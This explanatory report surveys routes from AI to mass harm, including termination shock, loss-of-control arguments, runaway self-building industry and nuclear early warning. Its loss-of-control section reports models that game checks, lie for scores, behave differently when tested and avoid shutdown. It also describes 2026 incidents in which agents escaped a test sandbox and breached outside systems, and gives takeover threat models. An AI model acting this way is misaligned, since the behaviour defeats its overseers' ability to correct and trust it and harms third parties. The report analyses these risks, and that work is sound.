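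After geoengineering stopped suddenly in the model, temperature velocities had a global median of more than 10 km a year. In *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, an essay on the study for the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, Trisos writes that species would have to shift almost three times as fast as under warming without geoengineering. Many trees, corals and small animals could not keep up. The velocity measures how fast species would need to move, not how many would die out. Trisos also points out that the cooling could help some ecosystems threatened by heat. In the University of Maryland's *Unsustained Geoengineering Could Have Animals 'Running' for Their Lives*, he says that an abrupt start and stop may be unlikely, although political turmoil could force one.

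Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that a programme could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if a few powerful countries ran it by agreement and kept spare equipment. They note that everyone would have a strong motive to avoid the shock, and that no single party could end a programme that many others could continue.

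SRM360's *What is termination shock?* explains that operators would also have months to restart without an appreciable rise in temperature, because the particles fall slowly. As a rough illustration, if the haze decays with a time constant of one year, 78% of it remains after three months and 61% after six.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, accept that such a buffer exists but are less reassured by it. They judge the risk from a small, well-coordinated programme negligible, but worry that another disaster could interrupt a large programme that must run almost perfectly for decades. In a later version of the paper, Tang and Kemp (2024) give the example of a solar storm on the scale of one in 1859, which could disable electrical systems for months or possibly years. Such an outage would outlast the buffer, and the storm could also damage the spare equipment.

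An AI control failure would be a milder version of the same problem. No country runs a large geoengineering programme, so the effects of such a failure can only be inferred. If the control software crashed, people would have months to start planning the flights themselves. Backup fleets would help less if they all ran the same faulty software, but pilots could still fly without it. A termination shock would follow only if the failure also left the programme without aircraft, fuel, supplies or political agreement for most of a year.

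A controller that kept working but made bad decisions could be harder to deal with. Cooling one hemisphere much more than the other can disrupt rainfall, and natural variation in weather might hide the error for a season or more. After a large volcanic eruption, operators might have to reduce injections within weeks and perhaps increase them in the opposite hemisphere, leaving little time to check the software's advice. In all of these cases, the warming masked by the haze would come from decades of greenhouse gas emissions, not from AI.

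### Which routes could be sudden

Extra oil and gas could not cause a sudden catastrophe by themselves. An additional 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for thirty years would warm the planet by about 0.003°C, and governments would have decades to respond.

A shared farming error could cause damage within one growing season, before farmers could replant, but the damage would be unlikely to reach a global scale. If one AI adviser served farms growing a tenth of the world's cereals, and its mistake reduced their harvest by a third, the world would lose about 3% of its supply. Global stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use. China holds more than half of those stocks, so prices could still rise sharply and hunger could spread in countries that import their food. But farmers would see the failed crop and could ignore the adviser the next year. A fishery or forest could collapse within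 a few years and might not recover, although the loss would probably be regional.

Of the routes in this section, only termination shock could cause abrupt ecological harm across the whole planet. It would require a programme large enough to mask a lot of warming and an interruption long enough to exhaust the buffer. AI would be most dangerous if it caused a wider breakdown that kept the aircraft grounded.

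## How could losing control of AI systems lead to mass harm?

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot readily be corrected or stopped. This excludes a program that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off. It also differs from the ecological cases, in which people decide what an AI system is for and the damage comes from emissions, shared mistakes or breakdowns.

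The usual argument that loss of control could lead to mass harm has five premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals that developers intended.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding correction would help a system achieve many different goals.
4. Some systems gain so much influence that people cannot reverse it.
5. Many people then die, either in a conflict with the systems or as a side effect of what the systems do.

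The conclusion needs all five.

### Goals that nobody chose

Here, a system pursues a goal if it keeps choosing actions that bring some result closer and tries another way when one fails. A chess program does this without any desire to win. Companies are building agents that pursue goals for hours at a time, because an agent that finishes a job is worth more than one that answers questions about it. Progress has been fast. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports figures that the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in a lecture that November. On a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI systems did acceptable work on roughly 40%, up from under 2% a year earlier.

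However, an agent's goal usually ends with its task, so success at a ten-hour job doesn't show that the agent has an aim that lasts beyond it. Supporters of the argument reply that developers have good commercial reasons to lengthen the tasks, and that some jobs, such as defending a company's network, never end. The first premise is already true of short-term goals but is still a prediction about lasting ones.

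The second premise rests on how developers make these systems. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that developers grow AI instead of building it. An automatic process adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Programmers can usually fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line, but a trained network has no such line.

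Training also rewards what a grader can measure, which may differ from what the developer wants. An agent told to make a program pass a set of checks could repair the program or tamper with the checks, and a grader that only counts passes would reinforce either. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which presents Christiano's lectures, current methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. Penalties for this sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

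Most AI products, however, do roughly what their users ask, and their makers lose money when they don't. Testing should catch the worst faults before release, but a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

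Testing can still expose faults in a system that sometimes recognises tests. If a system misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real, a hundred tests that it doesn't recognise have a more than 99% chance of exposing the fault. But if it misbehaves only when it appears to have a chance to escape its operators, tests will expose the fault only if they imitate that chance convincingly. There is good evidence that training leaves systems with unintended behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it gives them unintended long-term aims.

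### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern neural networks, defends the third premise. According to Inc. Russia, he believes that a system trying to complete its tasks will inevitably conclude that it needs to survive and gain more control. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website online. Extra computers and the administrator's password would help it do that. Even an agent with no fear of death would have a reason to prevent the administrator from shutting it down, because its plan would work better if it were still running.

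Such behaviour may be rare even if it is useful in principle. Seizing resources takes effort and risks detection, and an agent with an hour to book a flight would gain nothing from it. Developers can also train systems to accept correction. Soares cites cases in which AI systems tried to avoid shutdown, but concedes that they arose in "somewhat contrived lab conditions".

One answer is that only a few systems need to behave this way. Christiano argues in an earlier essay, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that whatever tends to expand its own influence will come to dominate a complex system unless something suppresses it. His examples include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If one agent in a thousand started copying itself and the number of copies doubled every week, they would outnumber the other agents after ten weeks. The copies would need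 computers, though, and whoever pays for the computers might notice, so how far influence-seeking spreads depends on how closely people watch.

### Influence that people cannot reverse

The fourth premise requires AI systems to beat human institutions, or at least hold out against them. Christiano expects their advantages to lie in hacking, persuasion and politics, control of robots and drones, and new weapons. They could also recruit human allies and exploit quarrels between people. In his second lecture, Christiano said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

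Switching off the computers that run an out-of-control AI system is easy if they are all in one data centre under one owner. It is much harder if copies are running in several countries, or if hospitals and armies depend on the system. A government may also hesitate if it thinks its rivals will keep their systems running. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

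The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that any AI system could get so far ahead of the others. Most innovation has come in small steps spread over many industries and places, and sharing has let most of the world benefit from even the biggest advances. On this view, other AI systems and their owners would be strong enough to restrain one that escaped human control.

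Hanson allows for one exception, based on how humans displaced most pre-human species, which could not share innovations well. A group of AI systems might do the same to people if its members shared their gains with each other and people could not keep up. Rival systems would also be a poor check if companies had trained them by similar methods and given them the same flaw. Neither possibility has a real precedent to test it against.

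People could also lose control of AI gradually. Christiano's earlier essay describes a world in which companies and public bodies use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Police forces, for example, might use it to reduce complaints without reducing crime. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, although he thought a rapid final loss of control could follow.

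### From lost control to mass death

Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if survivors could no longer keep their environment habitable. The early deaths would come from conflict, such as attacks on the services people need, or a war that the AI systems provoked. The later deaths could be a side effect of the systems taking over land, water or energy for their own projects. Machines that multiplied without limit would be the extreme case. Soares considers the death of everyone on Earth the most likely result of building superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best human at every mental task.

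But an AI system could control people without killing them. It might keep them alive because they are useful, or leave them alone because fighting them would do it more harm than good. An AI takeover without mass deaths could still be an existential catastrophe, but it would not meet the forecasters' threshold. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, accepts that AI could amplify cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out.

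Mass harm is much easier to cause than extinction. Even a failed takeover by AI systems could kill millions of people if the struggle interrupted food, power or medical care for long enough. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about what such systems would do, and no past event is similar enough to estimate how many people would die.

### Less time to correct mistakes

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each improvement could speed up the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes a third less time than the last. Four generations would then arrive in about 29 months, instead of the 48 months they would take if development did not speed up.

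Faster AI progress is dangerous if people cannot correct mistakes equally fast. Suppose a flaw that is only a nuisance today would become dangerous in systems due in two years, and researchers need 18 months to find and fix it. They would finish six months early. If AI progress became twice as fast, those systems would arrive in 12 months, six months before the fix. AI could also speed up the safety work, and the fix would arrive just in time if it took 12 months instead of 18, but laws and long trials are harder to speed up.

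In September 2026 it was unclear how much AI research had accelerated. Dario Amodei, the head of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main cause of recent advances. But the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which was not enough to establish that the pace had doubled. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the record of released models alone was consistent with one jump, at the model Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace.

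Stronger evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. They estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

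The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

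Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a much larger gain, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers deserve caution. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions in an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that people find it hard to answer surveys of this kind accurately.

Bottlenecks could also explain part of the gap. In a model by METR researcher Kwa, who stresses that some colleagues disagree with him, work other than coding can limit the benefit of faster coding. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project speeds up only about 1.8 times. Experiments still take time to run, and somebody has to decide which ones to run.

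METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's AI development from accelerating further over the next year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The pace of progress at Anthropic has very probably increased and may have doubled, but these figures don't show whether safety work has kept up.

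### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test environment meant to isolate them while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was assessing their skill at cyberattacks. The agents reached the internet and affected both OpenAI's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the action against Hugging Face. They divided the work among themselves.

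Other companies' models have also acted without permission. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package, the kind that other programmers build into their own products.

These incidents are good evidence for the second premise. The agents did harmful things that nobody had authorised, and at OpenAI hundreds of them did so together. The incidents also give some support to the third premise, because the OpenAI agents sought access to other systems when it helped with their task.

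Christiano himself says the OpenAI agents were cheating to get a good mark, so their behaviour is not evidence of a drive for power. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast that republished the lectures, summarises Christiano's view that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. An agent in a hacking test also has a reason to hack, so the same behaviour from one doing a company's accounts would be more worrying.

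The incidents are evidence that the agents could break into systems, but not that they could hold on to power against determined opposition. To do that, they would have had to keep themselves supplied with computers and electricity while people who knew about them tried to cut them off. OpenAI was able to change how it tests and protects its agents after the incidents.

### Christiano's warning and "normal technology"

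Christiano has drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same events. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led AI safety work for the US government, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. On 9 November, speaking for himself in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as one person against the US military.

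He said the odds of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the odds will be much lower because he doesn't expect development to go that fast, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high given realistic government responses. He also said that no quantitative model exists and that any number is a subjective opinion. His own estimates have changed quickly. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a week after the first lecture, he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

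Some experts reject these arguments entirely. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, says they "just don't really hold water." He suspects that such scenarios help AI companies recruit.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a more developed alternative. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to rebuild their work around them. Adoption tends to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a capable system can do little without money, access and authority, and that people decide how much of each to give it. They expect that a system would normally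 have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. They therefore have more confidence in restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs than in giving AI perfect goals.

This argument is strong against scenarios in which a system becomes powerful through intelligence alone. It applies less well to the July incident, because the agents obtained access that nobody had granted. AI research may also be an exception to slow adoption, because a company that builds a better research assistant can use it the same day, without waiting for hospitals or banks to change how they work.

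Faster progress inside AI companies may still take years to affect the rest of the world. Patel raises one sign of this delay when he asks Christiano in an interview why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. The two camps would learn most from evidence about the steps between faster progress and its wider effects, such as whether AI systems that become better at research also become harder to stop, and whether companies give them more authority before they have been shown to be trustworthy.

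### What governments would need to know first

RAND has tried to find out how officials might react if control of AI failed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council. They had to advise the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, though at first they were not sure who was behind it.

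The most urgent need was to identify the attacker, because participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. A government that blamed China might threaten retaliation, but if the AI agents were acting alone, it might need Chinese help to remove them from computers in China. A wrong guess in the first hours could lead to a conflict between nuclear powers.

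Christiano warns that AI systems could create confusion about who was behind an attack, leaving people unable to tell whether the AI was acting on its own or a government or company was abusing it. An order to shut down data centres might then look like a seizure of power, and some of the people needed to carry it out might refuse.

Officials would also need to know how far the agents had spread, which essential services depended on the affected computers, and whether switching those computers off would stop the attack or only move it elsewhere. They might be slow to recognise the emergency. Somani and colleagues found no shared framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

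Participants in the exercise wanted three things in place before any crisis: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient and that responding to a real rogue agent might be nearly impossible. The exercise does not show that such an attack is likely. Its scenario also began with agents that had already spread widely, and a government that detected them earlier would have a better chance of stopping them.

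## Could an economy of self-building machines make Earth uninhabitable?

Machines that could build more machines without human workers might multiply much faster than any economy has ever grown. They would need land, metal and energy, and almost all the energy would end up as heat. If nobody limited them, they could displace farms and forests or overheat the planet, even if no person or AI system intended harm. This is the most direct proposed route from advanced AI to ecological destruction, because it doesn't depend on a war, a disease or a failed power grid.

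### Destruction as a side effect

The best-known version comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares leads. An online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, compares people to chimpanzees. Humans are driving chimpanzees towards extinction because they want land and timber, not out of hatred. A superintelligence that didn't care about people could destroy the habitat people depend on in the same way.

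Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to have many goals, and they think just one without a natural limit would give it a use for every resource it could reach. Even a system that only wanted a car to be red could keep using energy to check the paint and guard the car. A system that wanted only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and stripping Earth of its resources would be the simplest way to get the rest. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that humans tend to die as a side effect.

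Asteroids and other planets hold far more material than Earth's surface, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could take both. Leaving people alone would mean giving up some resources, though few, so the system would need a reason to do it. Soares adds in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, that living things are a useful fuel. He recalls, without having checked recently, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. That is a small, one-time gain, so the land would be worth more as a site for factories and power plants.

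### How fast machines could multiply

An industrial explosion is a proposed feedback loop in which automated factories build more automated factories at an accelerating rate. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates how fast this could happen and divides the process into three stages.

The process begins with AI directing human workers. Sensors track each person's work, and AI systems give advice and reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that output doubles from better workers, triples from better-run firms, and doubles again from people who take up manual work after AI has replaced them in offices. It rounds the combined effect to a one-time tenfold gain. Robots then replace the workers, and a network of factories becomes able to make every machine it contains, although no single robot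 can copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines are built of parts not much bigger than molecules. Forethought expects these machines to multiply fastest because small things take less time to build.

Forethought estimates in two ways how long the first robot economy would take to double. One uses the output of existing factories. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints both figures as billions). If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

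The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost perhaps $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied so quickly would soon need new factories, which take a year or two to build, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves this, because AI would do the work of the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the cost.

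Forethought trusts the second method less than the first and says it has low confidence in the whole note. One line of the appendix even gives the initial doubling time as "a few years". The first method leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, because their equipment does not count as manufacturing capital. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

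Growth could speed up over time, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the number of robots would grow 33,000-fold (fifteen doublings) in less than six years, compared with fifteen years at a constant rate. This pattern could not continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into six years.

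Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Its evidence is that fruit flies, which have simple brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. But self-building machines would have to mine metal and make microchips, which animals don't have to do.

### When heat becomes the limit

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 TW, which adds 0.04 W/m² of heat by the same energy-balance calculation as for data centres. To match the 3.7 W/m² of forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, non-solar power would have to grow to about 1,900 TW, nearly 100 times present energy use, or between six and seven doublings. That would take about seven years at one doubling a year, or about 230 years at 2% annual growth, which is close to the average since the 1960s.

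The oceans would delay the warming. When the heat reached 3.7 W/m² after seven years of yearly doublings, the planet would have warmed by less than 1°C. But each doubling would release about as much heat as all the earlier ones combined, so 6°C of warming could follow within roughly three to five more years.

This calculation assumes that all of the world's energy use doubles every year from the start. A robot economy that began with only the 55 GW used by data centres would need 15 doublings to reach 1,900 TW. That would take 15 years at one doubling a year, or less than six years with the acceleration described above.

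Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, ask how long any technological civilisation could keep growing before its heat ruined its planet. Their simplest model gives the warming as:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1

Here T₀ is the starting temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the added heat, and F is the sunlight the planet absorbs, about 240 W/m². For 6°C of warming, Q has to be 8.6% of F, or about 20 W/m².

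One threshold is 6°C of warming, because models of how extinctions spread through ecosystems suggest that rapid warming of this size could collapse global biodiversity. The other is 42°C, at which so much water vapour could reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans. At 1% annual growth, a civilisation that started with humanity's energy use in 1800 would reach dangerous temperatures in less than 1,000 years.

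The "Kelvin limit" is the point at which waste heat would raise Earth's surface to 100°C. The table compares these thresholds, starting from the 20 TW used today.

| Threshold | Added heat, W/m² | Multiple of present energy use | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing of doubled carbon dioxide | 3.7 | 95 | 7 | 230 |
| 6°C of warming | 20 | 520 | 9 | 320 |
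| 42°C of warming | 170 | 4,400 | 12 | 420 |
| Surface at 100°C | 435 | 11,000 | 13 | 470 |

The model leaves out the further effects of warming, such as extra water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. If doubling carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, the usual estimate, then warming of 6°C would take only about twice the heat in the first row, or one more doubling.

The Kelvin limit comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, who calculate that the world could reach it in 67 years. They assume that all the world's energy use grows at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, mistakes their starting figure of 633 exajoules a year for the demand from data centres alone, when it is the whole world's energy use. If data centres alone grew at 15% a year, they would take about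 106 years to produce the same heat.

Nachtrieb and Smith also start from about −18°C, the average temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 15°C would bring their limit forward by about five years. DSHR's Blog points out that 67 years is too long for a habitability limit, because Earth would become unliveable well before its surface reached 100°C.

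In the more extreme scenario that closes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a superintelligence boils the oceans by using them as coolant. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe this as their best guess at what physics allows, and call the specific technologies speculative. At 1,900 TW, boiling the oceans away would take about 60,000 years. To do it in ten years, the machines would have to double another 12 or 13 times, and the heat would kill almost everything on Earth long before the oceans were gone.

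### The microscopic version

The fear that machines could copy themselves until they consumed the living world is much older than today's AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if each machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, one would become 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of material first. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

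Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that living things show self-copying at this scale is possible. Bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without consuming everything else, but they compete for food and other organisms eat them. Nobody knows whether an artificial replicator could escape these limits.

Robert Freitas had earlier calculated how fast such machines could destroy the biosphere, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of ecosystems. He estimated that the machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of living matter they converted. Machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would give off more heat and so be easier to detect. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring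 would allow time to respond.

His result fits the larger calculation. All living things have a combined dry mass of about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Converting them over 20 months would release heat at about 2,000 TW, which is close to the extra heating from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Early designers thought they could not avoid self-copying. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, for example, J. Storrs Hall called it a major requirement for highly productive molecular manufacturing. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A nanofactory could use purified chemicals and be unable to move, feed on natural materials or evolve. They thought a replicator that could survive in the wild would be difficult to build and offer little profit. They wanted such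 devices banned, but considered new weapons a greater danger.

This is a good argument against grey goo as an industrial accident, but it doesn't rule out someone building a replicator on purpose, or factories multiplying. In an earlier paper, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix calculated how long a factory would take to duplicate itself. Even if every nanofactory stayed indoors, billions of them would take up land and give off heat.

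### What could slow the machines down

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raises the most practical objection in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). She was answering an essay by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagined robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. Hossenfelder points out that manufacturers can't make more of an advanced product without also making more of all its components. Somebody has to mine the materials, move them and approve the plans. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just planning its next particle collider. She expects a robot revolution to take "decades at best".

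Forethought replies that the first robots could come from existing factories converted to make them, and that companies have built very ambitious factories in less than a year. It adds that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was high. But those industries drew their materials and workers from a much larger economy that did not have to double with them. A self-building economy would have to double its mines and power lines as well as its robots, and could grow only as fast as the slowest of them. If mines needed five years to double, the 1,900 TW economy would take about 33 years to build instead of seven.

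Experiments would also take time. AI might design a new alloy in an afternoon, but if the alloy has to survive ten years in seawater, somebody must test it in seawater for that long or find a faster test that reliably predicts the result. More laboratories could test more alloys at once, but each test would take just as long. Forethought accepts that progress in some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion had supplied more equipment for experiments.

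These delays could turn years into decades, but they would not stop growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of objections to the idea, also finds it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would prevent explosive growth this century. The limits it cites, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy of a computation, are still far from being reached. The heat limit is much closer if energy use grows in step with output, but it might not stop the machines, because they could keep working at temperatures that would kill people.

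Solar power would avoid much of the extra heat. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and efficient panels would still add about 30% as much heat as the power they supplied, because they would absorb light that the Earth would otherwise reflect. Switching to them would delay the heat threshold by less than two doublings. The true figure is uncertain because real panels waste most of the light they absorb, which raises the heat per unit of power, but clouds above them would still reflect some sunlight, which lowers it.

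A solar economy would also need a lot of land. A panel that converts 20% of the sunlight reaching the ground supplies about 37 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so generating 1,900 TW would take about 50 million square kilometres, a third of the world's land. Forethought estimates that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, or one for every 1.5 square metres of land. Ecosystems could not survive that, even if there were little extra heat.

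Moving industry into space would avoid both problems. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step, although Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. Cooling would be difficult because objects in a vacuum lose heat only by radiation, and Zhu and Zhu estimate that orbiting data centres would need several square kilometres of radiators. At 27°C, radiators for 1,900 TW would cover about two million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. An economy that could produce so much power could probably build them, but it would first have to grow on Earth.

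### The choice to stop

People could refuse to let the machines multiply. They would have plenty of warning, because two years before the heat matched the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, the machines would already be using more than 20 times as much energy as humanity uses now. But stopping might mean giving up large benefits. Forethought expects automated industry to offer cheap goods and medicines, and thinks a country that got far ahead could gain a decisive military advantage. Each government might therefore keep building for fear that its rivals would. Yet every government would lose from an uninhabitable planet, so rivals would have a strong reason to agree on a limit before they reached it.

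If humans could no longer correct the AI systems running the factories, those systems would decide whether to keep Earth liveable. A commenter on Soares's post agrees that development at the greatest possible speed would wreck the human habitat and kill many people, but guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay an AI system by about a month rather than a year. That would be a tiny loss to a system planning to use the resources of space, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that didn't care about humanity at all, and such a system would have no reason to accept even a month's delay.

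The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that nobody able to stop the expansion, human or machine, would value a habitable Earth enough to do so. The speed of growth affects when Earth would become uninhabitable, and the choice between fusion and solar power affects whether heat or loss of land would do the damage first. But if the world's energy use stopped growing after three doublings, it would add only about 0.3 W/m² of heat in total, less than a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

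## Could AI start a nuclear war?

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without any AI takeover or runaway industry. If AI helped to cause one, it would probably do so by amplifying existing risks. People would still own the weapons and give the order to use them, but AI would have shaped the information they acted on. An error or forgery could enter at any point between the sensors that watch for an attack and the leader who decides how to respond.

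### From sensor to launch order

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track the missiles in flight. Software picks out signals that look like an attack, officers judge whether the warning is real, and a leader may then have only minutes to decide how to respond. An AI system could give a false warning. Officers could also trust its warnings more than they should, a tendency known as automation bias.

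The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing, so he reported a false alarm, though he was not certain. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, which the system misidentified as rocket exhaust. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But he considered whether the attack made sense, and software would check this only if its designers had planned for it.

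Better software would not remove this danger. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system catches nearly every attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9% would be real, but the system would go more than 250 years between false alarms. Officers who had never seen it fail might trust it completely. In a crisis that raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, about 91% of the original system's alarms would be real, so a leader would be much more willing to act on a false one.

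AI advisers could summarise reports, draft options and predict the enemy's response. This might give leaders more time to think, but it would also let them decide sooner, and each side might hurry because it expected the other to. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, says military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that people who come to depend on such advice may follow it with little deliberation, effectively leaving the AI in charge.

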